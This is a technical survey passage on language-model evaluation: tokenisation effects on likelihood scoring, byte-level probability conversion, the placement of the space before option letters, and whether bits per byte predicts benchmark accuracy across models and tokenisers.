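| NCC | As for the full correction, but gains should be averaged over tokens | 5 |
| NPSQ | The best option is the one that loses the largest share of its surprisal | 1 |

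MMLU has 14,042 questions with four options each, so scoring the answer text with the raw sum takes 56,168 runs. The prior corrections and NPSQ take 112,336, and NCC takes 337,008. Classification needs far fewer extra runs, because the labels stay the same and the evaluator can calculate their prior probabilities once for each prompt. Option-letter scoring with NPSQ needs one extra run per question.

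## Strings and prompts that can be tokenised in more than one way

Evaluators usually score only the canonical tokenisation of a text, although a model also gives some probability to other token sequences that spell the same text. Suppose a model gives the string "ab" a probability of 0.30 as one token and 0.02 as "a" followed by "b". The string's full probability is 0.32, but the usual score counts only the 0.30, which makes the loss 0.09 bits too high.

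A string's full probability, called its marginal likelihood, is the sum of the probabilities of all token sequences that spell it. Counting only the sequence the tokeniser produces usually causes a small error. Much larger errors arise when a prompt ends in the middle of what would normally be one token. In a multiple-choice test, a single space after "Answer:" can cause this.

### Adding up the other tokenisations

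Developers normally train a model on canonical tokenisations only. But softmax never gives a token zero probability, so the other tokenisations of a text also get a little. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vocabulary with the tokens *a*, *b*, *c*, *ab*, *ca* and *cab*, which can spell "cab" in four ways: *cab*, *ca* + *b*, *c* + *ab* and *c* + *a* + *b*. The number of ways grows exponentially with the length of the text. GPT-2's vocabulary can spell "Hello, world" in 78 ways, though the canonical one has most of the probability (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024, *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*).

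Nobody can score every sequence for a long text, so researchers estimate the sum by importance sampling:

1. Pick a tokenisation of the text at random, using a rule that picks each one with a known probability.
2. Divide the model's probability for that tokenisation by the probability of picking it.
3. Repeat, and average the results.

Suppose the rule picks the single token "ab" 90% of the time and the split version 10% of the time. Each sample then gives either 0.30 / 0.9 = 0.333 or 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2. In the long run these average 0.9 × 0.333 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.32, which is the full probability. The estimate converges fastest if the rule picks tokenisations in proportion to their probabilities under the model, because every sample then gives exactly 0.32 and one is enough.

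### How much probability the usual score misses

In *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, Cao and Rimell (2021) argue for the full sum because it separates the quality of the model from that of the tokeniser. They trained an English and a German model on news, using a Unigram tokeniser that can split a text in more than one way, and scored 128 tokenisations of each test document. The table gives perplexity per word. For the full sum, it shows the lowest estimate they obtained.

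| Test text | Canonical only | Full sum | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| English news | 22.62 | 22.56 | 0.3% |
| English Wikipedia | 60.22 | 59.71 | 0.8% |
| English scientific abstracts | 179.20 | 175.87 | 1.9% |
| German news | 37.16 | 37.08 | 0.2% |
| German web text | 194.02 | 192.21 | 0.9% |

The gap is larger for text that differs more from the training data. It also tended to be larger for documents where the tokeniser's split of the words was less certain.

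Some of Cao and Rimell's estimates were worse than the canonical score, which is impossible for the true sum. When they sampled tokenisations independently, for example, perplexity on English Wikipedia was 63.37 instead of 60.22. Repeated words were part of the problem. On the news test set, a word's average loss was 4.2 at its first appearance. It fell to 2.6 when the word was repeated in the same tokenisation, but rose to 16.7 when it was repeated in a different one. Random sampling produces many such mismatches, so most samples add almost nothing to the sum. Cao and Rimell got better estimates by splitting each word the same way throughout a document, but even then only about five of the 128 samples contributed significantly.

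Chirkova and colleagues developed a method that works with any tokeniser, including BPE. It cuts the text into blocks, roughly one per word, and lists up to 128 tokenisations of each block. The model scores these, and the method picks one in proportion to its probability before moving to the next block. They applied the method to the smallest GPT-2 model and a 1.7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, drawing 30 tokenisations for each sequence of 800 tokens.

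| Model and text | Canonical only (bits per character) | Full sum (bits per character) | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 0.942 | 0.939 | 0.30% |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia | 1.108 | 1.103 | 0.45% |
| GPT-2, Twitter | 1.961 | 1.930 | 1.56% |
| GPT-2, transcribed speeches | 1.023 | 1.003 | 1.99% |
| BLOOM, transcribed speeches | 0.902 | 0.900 | 0.23% |
| BLOOM, French | 0.800 | 0.799 | 0.10% |
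| BLOOM, Basque | 1.243 | 1.227 | 1.31% |
| BLOOM, C++ code | 0.605 | 0.599 | 0.98% |

Most of the gaps are below about 0.5%. The larger ones occur with informal or transcribed text, languages rare in BLOOM's training data, and some code. Long, rare words probably account for much of the difference. On Wikipedia, the method picked the canonical tokenisation with a probability above 0.999 for 90% of the blocks, including *larger* and *resemble*. The probability was below 0.5 for 0.7% of the blocks, such as *temnospondyls* and *semiaquatic*.

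The percentages in the two tables are not comparable because one set refers to perplexity and the other to its logarithm. The 1.9% decrease in perplexity for scientific abstracts corresponds to a decrease of only 0.36% in the loss per word.

When an evaluator compares two models, the error matters only if it is larger for one of them. On the transcribed speeches, BLOOM leads GPT-2 by 0.121 bits per character with the canonical scores and by 0.103 with the full sums. The ranking is the same, but about 15% of the canonical lead came from probability that the canonical scores left out.

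Vieira and colleagues report far larger gaps. When they added up the probabilities of the most probable tokenisations, the loss of Llama 3.2 1B fell from 0.76 to 0.64 bits per byte, or about 16%, and three other models showed similar decreases. They explain that the models give substantial probability to non-canonical sequences, and that the most probable sequence is often non-canonical. In contrast, *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) found that the canonical tokenisation is usually the most probable and has nearly all of the string's probability. All four large decreases come from the same 4,000 bytes of Wikipedia text (less than a thousand tokens), so something unusual in that passage could have affected every model. The estimates of 2% or less come from much larger samples and are more reliable.

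### Ruling out the other tokenisations

A program can exclude non-canonical sequences instead of adding up their probabilities, and rescale the probabilities of the canonical sequences to sum to 1. If the 0.02 for "a" + "b" is the only probability the model gives to non-canonical sequences, rescaling raises the probability of "ab" from 0.30 to 0.30 / 0.98 = 0.306. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) proves that its methods for removing probability from non-canonical sequences can only bring a model closer to the true distribution of token sequences. These methods also raised the likelihood of held-out text for several models.

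Forbidding these sequences makes sense for a model trained on canonical text, because for such a model they are mistakes. Some developers deliberately vary the tokenisation during training, to make a model less sensitive to how words are split or to teach it about spelling. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, prove that this adds to the loss:

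average loss of token sequences = average loss of strings + entropy of the tokeniser + mismatch

The entropy measures how unpredictably the tokeniser splits a given string. The mismatch is zero if the model splits strings in the same proportions as the tokeniser, and positive otherwise.

Suppose "ab" appears in training as one token half the time and as two tokens the other half. The tokeniser's choice then has an entropy of 1 bit. A model that gives the string a probability of 0.32 should ideally give each version 0.16, so its canonical score is 1 bit too high every time "ab" occurs. Comparing models by their canonical scores would therefore be unfair to this one.

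Varying only the tokenisation of the prompt does not have this drawback. The way a prompt is split into tokens adds no information about the continuation beyond the prompt's text, so the best possible loss on a canonical continuation stays the same. Wolf and colleagues also found that an OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters produced non-canonical tokens at a rate of 0.42 after training with heavy variation in both prompts and answers. The rate stayed below 0.001 when only the prompts varied.

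### Prompts that end inside a token

An evaluator can force a model into a non-canonical tokenisation by ending the prompt partway through what would normally be a single token. Suppose a text is "ab" 60% of the time and "ac" 40% of the time, and the tokeniser always turns "ab" into one token but has no token for "ac". The token "a" then appears in training only before "c". A model that has learned this perfectly will predict "c" whenever it receives the token "a", although the letter *a* is followed by "b" 60% of the time.

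The model's prediction is correct for the token sequences it was trained on. In those sequences, the token "a" implies that the next letter is not *b*, because the tokeniser would otherwise have produced a different token. But a user who typed only *a* did not mean to rule out *b*.

Phan, Amos and colleagues (2025) call this mismatch "tokenization bias" in *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles*. A prompt has this bias if the probability of the next byte given the prompt's bytes differs from the total probability of all tokens that start with that byte given the prompt's canonical tokens. They trained a small network on random strings of the letters A and B, where they knew the true probabilities. Its predictions were badly wrong after some prompts, but converting them to byte probabilities recovered the true values.

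A space at the end of a prompt can greatly change a model's predictions. Vieira and colleagues gave GPT-2 the prompt "In the kingdom of the blind, the". The model gave the token " one" a probability of 0.98 and completed the proverb with "one-eyed man is king". When the prompt ended with a space, the probability of "one" fell to 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the model continued with "ills of the world". GPT-2's tokeniser attaches a space to the word after it, so a separate space token followed by "one" hardly ever occurs in its training data.

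English users can mostly avoid the problem by not ending a prompt with a space or in the middle of a word. But Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* that this advice does not help in Chinese or Japanese, because a token can span several words and a prompt can end inside a token even if its last word is complete. Tokenisers with multi-word tokens, such as SuperBPE, cause the same problem in English. If "by the way" is one token, a prompt that ends with "by the" stops in the middle of it. Programmers also often ask for a completion halfway through a variable name.

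A common workaround, token healing, removes the prompt's last token and requires the next token to begin with the removed text. In the proverb, this removes the space and allows the model to generate " one". It fails when more than the last token needs to be replaced. GPT-2's tokeniser splits "Hello, worl" into "Hello", a comma, " wor" and "l". Removing "l" leaves " wor", so the model can't generate the token " world". It generates "l" again, and the resulting text is "worlwide".

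### From token probabilities to byte probabilities

A full solution calculates the probability of the next byte from the strings themselves:

p(next byte | prompt) = p(text begins with prompt + next byte) / p(text begins with prompt)

To find the probability that a text begins with a given string, a program adds the probabilities of all token sequences that cover the string. A sequence covers the string if it spells the whole string and ends with the token that completes it, even if that token runs past the string's end. The correction for word probabilities is a ratio of similar sums, restricted to word boundaries.

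In the example, the string "a" has two covering sequences, the token "ab" with probability 0.6 and the token "a" with probability 0.4, which add up to 1. The string "ab" has one, with probability 0.6. The probability of *b* after *a* is therefore 0.6 / 1 = 0.6, which is correct, although the same model gives *b* a probability of 0 after the token "a".

Vieira and colleagues count canonical and non-canonical token sequences. With GPT-2's vocabulary, 36,608 sequences cover the string "Hello, worl", where the last token may extend past the end of the string, but the one ending in the token " world" has 98.2% of the probability. Their program therefore reads the string character by character and keeps only the most probable sequences, grouping those that differ only in an unfinished last token. The number of groups it keeps, *K*, determines its speed and accuracy.

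Phan and colleagues count only canonical sequences, which makes the search much shorter. Once the program has chosen the last token, the text before it has only one canonical tokenisation. The program therefore works backwards from the end of the prompt, tries every token that could cover the last few bytes, and rejects any combination that the tokeniser would not produce. With a small example vocabulary, it finds three sequences for "yummy": *yum* + *my*, *yum* + *myu* and *yum* + *m* + *yum*. Token healing misses the last one because it removes only the final token, *my*.

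Hayase and colleagues also count only canonical sequences. A BPE sequence is canonical if every pair of neighbouring tokens is, so their program, ByteSampler, can reject non-canonical sequences by checking one pair at a time. It also handles tokenisers whose splitting of earlier text depends on later text. OLMo 2's tokeniser, for example, normally turns two spaces into a single token, but keeps them as separate tokens if a digit follows. A program that rejected the separate spaces before reaching the digit would lose the correct sequence. According to Hayase and colleagues, this dependence on later text makes the method of Phan and colleagues unsuitable for most recent open models.

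### What the conversion costs and how accurate it is

Hayase and colleagues compared how much computation several methods need on random 100-character pieces of text, about 80% of which ended in the middle of a word. The table shows, for each method, the average number of tokens the model has to process to handle the end of the prompt correctly.

| Method | Sequences counted | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
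| No correction | the prompt's canonical tokenisation | 23.5 |
| Vieira and colleagues, without a limit on *K* | all | 2.1 × 10³⁰ |
| Phan and colleagues | canonical | 73.0 |
| Phan and colleagues, reusing earlier results | canonical | 25.6 |
| ByteSampler | canonical | 24.2 |

ByteSampler adds an average overhead of less than one token. If it is used only to repair the end of a prompt, this overhead occurs once, because the model can then continue with ordinary tokens. Producing a whole text byte by byte is slower, since the model has to make several predictions for each token.

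Limiting *K* makes the method of Vieira and colleagues practical. With Llama 3.2 1B, the method processed about 115 bytes per second at *K* = 2, 65 at *K* = 8 and 5 at *K* = 128. They measured the error as the distance from the probabilities at *K* = 128, and it fell from 0.00025 at *K* = 2 to 0.00004 at *K* = 8, with little improvement after that. This measure leaves out any error that is also present at *K* = 128.

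To test accuracy, Hayase and colleagues cut off 100,000 documents at random points and had a model predict the next character. They used a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model for English and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model for Chinese. For comparison, the first row gives the loss of ordinary token prediction when the prompt ends at a token boundary.

| Method | English, bits per character | English, accuracy | Chinese, bits per character | Chinese, accuracy |
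|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token prediction | 0.85 | – | 3.50 | – |
| Next character, no correction | 6.94 | 29.5% | 5.47 | 32.8% |
| Next character, token healing | – | 71.6% | – | 49.2% |
| Next character, ByteSampler | 0.87 | 81.6% | 3.43 | 52.7% |

Without a correction, the loss on English is eight times as high as it should be. ByteSampler brings the loss to within about 2% of the token-level figure in both languages. The remaining differences are in opposite directions for the two languages, and may come partly from converting the token-level loss using an average token length from a separate sample.

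Methods that count only canonical sequences are exact only if the model gives no probability to non-canonical ones. This is nearly true of most models but false for a model trained on varied tokenisations.

Phan and colleagues show that the conversion to byte probabilities matters in practice when a prompt stops inside a token. They had CodeLlama 7B fill gaps in Python programs. In one prompt format, the model continues directly from the code before the gap, which often stops inside a token. In this format, 45.0% of the programs passed their tests with ordinary token prediction, 62.7% with token healing and 63.9% with byte probabilities. In another format, a special marker separates the earlier code from the answer, so no token could have crossed the boundary. The scores were almost the same in that format, at 64.9% with tokens and 65.7% with bytes.

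The conversion also made little difference on two multiple-choice tests scored by likelihood, MMLU and PIQA. For three models with 6 to 7 billion parameters, accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points. Byte probabilities also allow researchers to average the predictions of models with different tokenisers. Averaging the two best of these models gave 65.4% on MMLU, compared with 63.4% for the better of the two alone.

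All these methods may need extra runs of the model, which takes a lot of computation when a large model must produce byte probabilities for billions of bytes. In *Breaking the Token Ceiling*, Marathe, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) needed such probabilities to train small byte-level models to imitate Llama 3 8B. They developed two conversions that use only the token probabilities from a single run.

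In their example, the word is *Tiramisu*, and after "Tiram" the model gives the token "isu" a probability of 0.5, and "isk" and "is" 0.125 each. After the bytes "is", the next byte could come from "isu", from "isk", or from whatever token would follow "is", which takes another run of the model to predict. The conversion that takes less computation ignores this last possibility and rescales the rest, which gives *u* a probability of 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8 and *k* 0.2. The other conversion adds a symbol for the end of a token. It gives *u* 0.667, *k* 0.167 and the end symbol 0.167, so no probability is lost. A byte-level model trained this way also has to predict the end symbols, which takes about 31% more computation for the same amount of text. Its probabilities are also for bytes with token boundaries marked, rather than for plain text.

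### The space before an option letter

In option-letter scoring, the space between "Answer:" and the letter can be part of either the prompt or the answer. The evaluator scores the token "D" in the first case and " D" in the second. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that published studies are split between the two, and that the testing program Lighteval is inconsistent from one dataset to another.

There is a reasonable case for scoring either "D" or " D". The prompt lists each option's letter at the start of a line, with no space before it, so "D" is the token that appears in the list. But a tokeniser given "Answer: D" as a whole produces " D", so a prompt that ends with a separate space has the same fault as the prompt in the proverb example.

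*Mind the Gap* compares the two choices on 15 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. The table shows results for six of them on MMLU, with no solved examples in the prompt. Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy, so lower is better. To calculate it, the evaluator sorts the answers into ten groups by the probability of the chosen letter, finds the difference between average probability and accuracy in each group, and averages the differences, giving larger groups more weight.

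| Model | Accuracy, "D" | Accuracy, " D" | Calibration error, "D" | Calibration error, " D" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.3% | 58.0% | 7.4 | 1.7 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 60.2% | 60.3% | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5% | 63.9% | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.8% | 74.6% | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.3% | 82.6% | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.9% | 83.2% | 1.1 | 0.7 |

All 15 models were more accurate when the space was tokenised together with the answer letter, and the gain was statistically significant for 13. Calibration improved for 12. The choice also changed which model came first. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led by 0.4 points with the space in the prompt, while Qwen 2.5 72B led by 0.6 points with the space in the answer. Leaderboards often rank models on differences this small.

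These effects are modest compared with the collapse in the proverb, probably because the evaluator compares the letters only with one another. If the misplaced space makes all four letters a thousand times less probable, the evaluator still picks the same one. Its choice changes only when the probability of some letters falls by a larger factor than that of others. Some effects are larger, though, and moving the space to the letter raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 72B on HellaSwag by more than 11 points.

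Further tests on Llama 3.1 8B support the tokenisation explanation. With numbers instead of letters, the two choices gave identical results, because the model's tokeniser always separates a space from a digit and so produces the same tokens. Matching the letters in the list does not seem to help. Adding spaces to the list should turn its letters into tokens like " D", but it reduced the advantage of scoring " D" from 2.5 points to 1.4.

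The advantage was 1.9 points when the prompt contained five solved examples. It fell to 0.5 points, which was not significant, when the model wrote out its reasoning before the letter. By then the reasoning has usually determined the answer. Some other changes to the prompt affect accuracy far more than the space does. For instance, placing the options before the question lowered accuracy by about 16 points.

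*Mind the Gap* recommends always tokenising the space together with the letter, and comparing models only on results obtained this way. For the same reason, prompts for answer-text scoring should end at the colon, and each option should begin with its space. In languages written without spaces, an evaluator can tokenise the prompt and each option together and check whether any token crosses the boundary between them.

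With byte probabilities, the position of the space would not affect which option is chosen. If the space has a probability of 0.9 after "Answer:", moving it into the prompt divides every option's probability by 0.9 and leaves their order unchanged. But an evaluator using byte probabilities would also need to score the line break after the letter, because the byte *D* could begin a word such as "Definitely".

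## Whether lower bits per byte means better answers

Developers usually want to know how well a model will answer questions or write code, not only how well it predicts text. Many use BPB to estimate these abilities because it takes little compute to measure and is less noisy than most test scores. Across released models of many sizes, those with lower BPB tend to have higher test scores. The relationship is much weaker among models that differ mainly in their tokenisers.

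### Released models of many sizes

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 public models that differed in size, design, training data and tokeniser. They averaged each model's scores on 12 tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics. They also measured its bits per character on recent web pages, code and mathematics papers, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Every model had the same context limit of 1,900 tokens.

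The correlation between average bits per character and average score was −0.93, where −1 would mean the score rises in a perfect straight line as bits per character fall. Within each of the three areas, it was about −0.95. A straight line fitted to the overall results predicted a model's average score with a typical error of 3.1 points.

However, the correlation depends on compressing text that suits the test. It was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared knowledge scores with compression of code, or mathematics scores with compression of web pages. They also left the Qwen models out of the mathematics analysis, because these models had probably been trained on some of the test questions and scored higher than their compression predicted. Huang and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-trained models that have not yet had instruction training. For code models, *Is Compression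 Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) found a logarithmic relationship rather than a linear one.

Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, used the relationship between BPB and test scores to choose training data. They measured the BPB of 90 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on text from 9,841 websites. For each test, they selected training text from the websites where lower BPB correlated most strongly with higher scores. They trained small models on text chosen by seven methods and ranked the methods on eight tests. Their method had an average rank of 1.75, compared with 3.75 for text chosen at random. Only a hand-made filter combined with manual selection by language did better, at 1.375.

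Thrush and colleagues also predicted how models left out of the calculation would rank. The predictions were accurate even for the models with the smallest and largest vocabularies, but less accurate for models with unusual training data.

### The BPB of the correct answer

Developers often train small models to decide how to train a large one. Accuracy is a coarse measure for this purpose because it doesn't change when a model gives the correct answer more probability but still ranks another answer first. The BPB of the correct answer reflects these gradual changes.

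Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used it to predict the accuracy of two models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They trained 16 smaller models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, for about 1% of the large models' computing cost. The prediction had two steps:

1. Estimate the large model's BPB on correct answers from its number of parameters and training tokens.
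2. Convert this BPB, *L*, into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = a / (1 + exp(−k × (L − L₀))) + b

The constants *a*, *b*, *k* and *L₀* come from fitting the curve to the small models' results. The predictions were within 2 points of the true accuracy on MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa, and about 4 points off on average across eight tests. Predictions from a loss that included the wrong options were less accurate on MMLU and HellaSwag.

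Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, studied the choice of training data by checking how often small models ranked two collections of text in the same order as the largest models did. They used models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 collections. The rankings matched more often on tests with a high signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the largest difference between any two models' scores, and the noise is how much one model's score varies near the end of training, each divided by the average score.

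Replacing the usual score with bits per byte raised this ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a test of writing short Python programs. The small models' rankings became more reliable on 90% of the tests.

These results support using BPB to compare training data or model sizes. They provide little evidence about using it to compare tokenisers, because studies of this kind mostly keep the tokeniser fixed, as Schaeffer and Koyejo note. Bhagia and colleagues divided by bytes to reduce the tokeniser's influence, but all their models shared the same design and mix of training data.

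### Lower BPB without higher accuracy

Untrained models differ in BPB on ordinary text. Schaeffer and Koyejo showed that they also differ in BPB on test answers, even though their accuracy stays at chance. They scored untrained models with 81 BPE tokenisers on several multiple-choice tests. The table shows results for three of the vocabulary sizes on MMLU with option-letter scoring, where the correct answer is two bytes long (a space and a letter).

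| Vocabulary size | Tokens in the answer | Cost of the answer | BPB | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2 | 2 × 8 = 16 bits | 8.00 | 22.95% |
| 413 | 1 | 8.7 bits | 4.34 | 22.95% |
| 1,048,576 | 1 | 20 bits | 10.00 | 22.95% |

Accuracy is the same at every vocabulary size because an untrained model gives every token the same probability. The letter A never takes more tokens than the other letters, and the testing program picks the first option in a tie, so it always picks A, which is correct for 22.95% of the questions. With answer-text scoring, bits per byte was lowest at a vocabulary of 38,968 tokens, but accuracy again stayed close to chance.

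Trained models provide more relevant evidence. In *TokEval*, Meister (2026) trained models on the same documents with 85 tokenisers. Schaeffer and Koyejo used these models to measure BPB on each test's own problems and reference answers. HumanEval is another Python programming test, and BLiMP tests whether a model can identify which of two sentences is grammatical.

| Test | Correlation of BPB with score | Strongest correlation the noise would allow |
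|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | +0.02 | 0.90 |
| MBPP | −0.22 | 0.51 |
| HumanEval | −0.28 | 0.77 |
| GSM8K | −0.30 | 0.66 |

If lower BPB reliably meant better answers, these correlations would be strongly negative, but even the strongest of them accounts for only 9% of the variation in scores. For BLiMP, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.27 to +0.31, and the interval for MBPP also includes zero.

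Noise partly explains why the correlations are weak. The scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much between tokenisers as between repeated training runs with the same tokeniser. The last column shows the correlation that a perfect relationship would produce with this much noise. Every observed correlation is less than half that value, so noise alone does not explain the weakness.

Limisiewicz defended BPB measured on held-out text, not on the text of the test. BPB on held-out text worked considerably better for GSM8K, where the rank correlation was −0.65. The correlation was −0.26 for HumanEval, −0.16 for MBPP and +0.11 for BLiMP. With multilingual text, the correlation with MBPP was +0.36, so tokenisers with higher BPB tended to produce models that scored higher on MBPP.

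Schaeffer and Koyejo object that a correlation between BPB on one kind of text and a score on another does not show that BPB measures the tested ability. This may not matter to a developer who only wants to predict the score, but they would still need to know in advance which text predicts which test. A poor choice can mislead them badly, since the correlation changes sign on multilingual text.

### Other comparisons of tokenisers

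Several other studies have found that BPB and test scores disagree about tokenisers. Schaeffer and Koyejo quote Liu and colleagues, the developers of SuperBPE, who kept model size and training computation fixed and found the two rankings "not consistent". Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens that decide a test score tend to be among the hardest to predict. A tokeniser could therefore lower BPB by making easy text even easier to predict, without helping on those tokens. In a 2026 study by Sander Land, Unigram tokenisers consistently had lower BPB than BPE tokenisers over twenty training runs, but the test scores were too noisy to separate most of the methods.

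Meister looked for properties of a tokeniser that predict how well a model will do, using 29 tokenisers with about 128,000 tokens each. How evenly a tokeniser used its vocabulary correlated at −0.80 with BPB on text in the training languages, but did not correlate significantly with BLiMP or MBPP scores. How well token boundaries matched the units of program code correlated at 0.61 with MBPP scores, but only at 0.16 with BPB on code. Meister attributes the MBPP result to how the tokenisers handle line breaks.

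A developer who chose a tokeniser for low BPB might therefore overlook a property that matters for programming. But the sample was small, and Meister warns that a non-significant correlation means "not detected" rather than absent. On a multilingual grammar test, five properties correlated significantly with accuracy when compared within each language, and in each case the property that went with lower BPB also went with higher accuracy.

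Lower BPB can accompany a poorer fit between tokeniser and language. On languages absent from training, models whose tokenisers split text into more pieces tended to have lower BPB. Meister suggests that models given short, byte-like pieces spread their probability widely, while longer pieces lead them to make confident mistakes based on the languages they were trained on. Log-likelihood penalises confident mistakes heavily, so models given short pieces can get a lower BPB without having learned more about the language.

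In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) tested how well models cope with altered text. They trained 14 models that had the same design, initial settings and number of training tokens, but each used a different existing tokeniser. Because the number of tokens was fixed, the amount of text varied from about 100 gigabytes for a byte-level tokeniser to 471 gigabytes for Gemma 2's. They chose easy questions that most of the models could answer, then added typing errors, removed accents or changed the formatting.

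The model with the TokenMonster tokeniser lost the smallest share of its accuracy, 17% on average, while the others lost 22 to 27%. TokenMonster has only 32,000 tokens, all learned from English text, although the questions were in five languages. Its model did less well on the unaltered questions. Standard measures of compression, such as tokens per word, did not explain the differences in robustness. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect TokenMonster helps because it splits the same word more consistently.

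### Three parts of an answer's cost

Schaeffer and Koyejo explain the mismatch by splitting the number of bits that a correct answer costs into three parts:

- **Format cost:** −log₂ p(any listed option)
- **Decision cost:** −log₂ p(right option | a listed option)
- **Wording cost:** −log₂ p(exact wording | right option)

All three are also conditional on the prompt, and by the chain rule they add up to the full cost of the correct answer. BPB includes all three, but accuracy based on the raw sum of log-probabilities depends only on how the model divides its probability among the options, which the decision cost measures.

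In the earlier question about mould spores, the model gave " goggles" a probability of 1/256 and the correct answer, " breathing mask", 1/4096. The correct answer therefore had 1/17 of their combined probability. If another model gave both options 16 times as much probability, it would have lower bits per byte on each, but the correct answer's share would still be 1/17.

| | First model | Second model |
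|---|---|---|
| Format cost | 7.9 bits | 3.9 bits |
| Decision cost | 4.1 bits | 4.1 bits |
| Total cost | 12 bits | 8 bits |
| BPB of the correct answer | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Choice by raw sum | goggles | goggles |

The second model's BPB is a third lower, yet it makes the same mistake. The bits added by the format can affect the choice if the evaluator divides each log-likelihood by length. Then the first model chooses the better answer, " breathing mask" (−0.80 bits per byte against −1.0), but the second chooses " goggles" (−0.50 against −0.53) despite its lower BPB.

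The choice of wording adds no bits in this example because each option has only one accepted wording. It matters when a model writes a program or a solution, where many different texts can be correct. Suppose two models each give a total probability of 0.6 to programs that pass a test. One gives 0.5 to the reference program and 0.1 to an equivalent program, and the other does the reverse. Both models pass the test 60% of the time, but the reference program takes 1 bit under the first model and 3.3 bits under the second.

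Any alternative to BPB that rewards only the true probabilities of exact texts has the same problem. If people really write the two programs with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, such a score must prefer the first model, whereas a score that ignores wording must rate the models equally.

Correct answers on MMLU average 44.3 bytes. An untrained model with a vocabulary of about 39,000 tokens needs about 135 bits on average to encode one, of which 95.5 are format cost and 40.0 are decision cost. Choosing at random among four options would take only 2 bits. The decision cost is much higher because each token takes about 15 bits, so the model assigns much more probability to whichever option has the fewest tokens. Increasing the vocabulary to about a million tokens adds 27.8 bits, 20.0 of them to the format cost, and accuracy stays at chance.

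### Which part changes with the tokeniser

To see whether trained models behave the same way, Schaeffer and Koyejo split the costs for 49 released models. Sixteen models, covering 14 tokenisers, came from Altıntaş and colleagues, and 33, covering 24 tokenisers, came from Meister. The table shows how much the decision cost changes, on average, when BPB changes by 1 from one tokeniser to another. The format cost makes up the rest. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

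| Test | Answer text, 14 tokenisers | Answer text, 24 tokenisers | Letters, 14 tokenisers | Letters, 24 tokenisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.33 | 0.08 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| HellaSwag | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| GPQA | 0.19 | 0.25 | −0.07 | 0.03 |

All 16 values are below 0.5, so most of the difference in BPB between tokenisers comes from the format cost. The letter results are less informative than those for answer text, because all these models scored at chance when answering with a letter.

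The decision cost tracked accuracy more closely than BPB on some tests. Across the 24 tokenisers, its rank correlation with answer-text accuracy on ARC-Easy was −0.89, compared with −0.37 for BPB. On MMLU, the correlations were similar, at −0.43 for the decision cost and −0.47 for BPB.

HellaSwag is a partial exception, since BPB correlated with accuracy there at −0.81. People wrote the correct endings, while an older language model wrote the wrong ones. A model that predicts human writing better therefore raises the likelihood of the correct endings more than that of the wrong ones, even if it has not understood the passage. When Schaeffer and Koyejo removed the passages, the models still picked the correct ending 31% of the time, compared with 36% with the passages and 25% by chance.

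### Why the correlations differ so much

The correlation can be strong across released models and weak across tokenisers because it depends on which models are included. Suppose three small models have BPB values of 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92 and test scores of 40, 42 and 40. Three large models have BPB values of 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72 and scores of 60, 62 and 60. Within each group the correlation is zero, but across all six models it is −0.99. In this example, BPB correctly separates the large models from the small ones but doesn't help in choosing among models of the same size.

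The general-purpose models that Huang and colleagues tested ranged from 6 to 72 billion parameters and had different training data. Such differences can affect both prediction and test scores far more than the tokeniser does. Lotz and colleagues trained models with six tokenisers at two sizes, about 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters. The larger models' average scores on English reasoning tests were 6 to 8 points higher, while the best and worst tokenisers at that size were only 1.6 points apart. Huang and colleagues' straight-line prediction was typically off by 3.1 points, about twice that gap, so even a reliable trend across models could not show which of these tokenisers was best.

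BPB is therefore more useful for comparing training data or model sizes with one tokeniser than for choosing a tokeniser. To choose a tokeniser, a developer needs test scores from several training runs with each candidate. On multiple-choice tests, the decision cost may be less noisy than accuracy, and it excludes the format cost.

The weak correlations may not apply to stronger models. The models in the two tokeniser collections have only about a billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues expected their finding to hold only once a model has clearly acquired the tested ability. Schaeffer and Koyejo similarly conjecture that prediction and the ability to pick the right answer become more closely linked as a model's probabilities approach the true ones. Comparing larger models that differ only in their tokenisers would test this.
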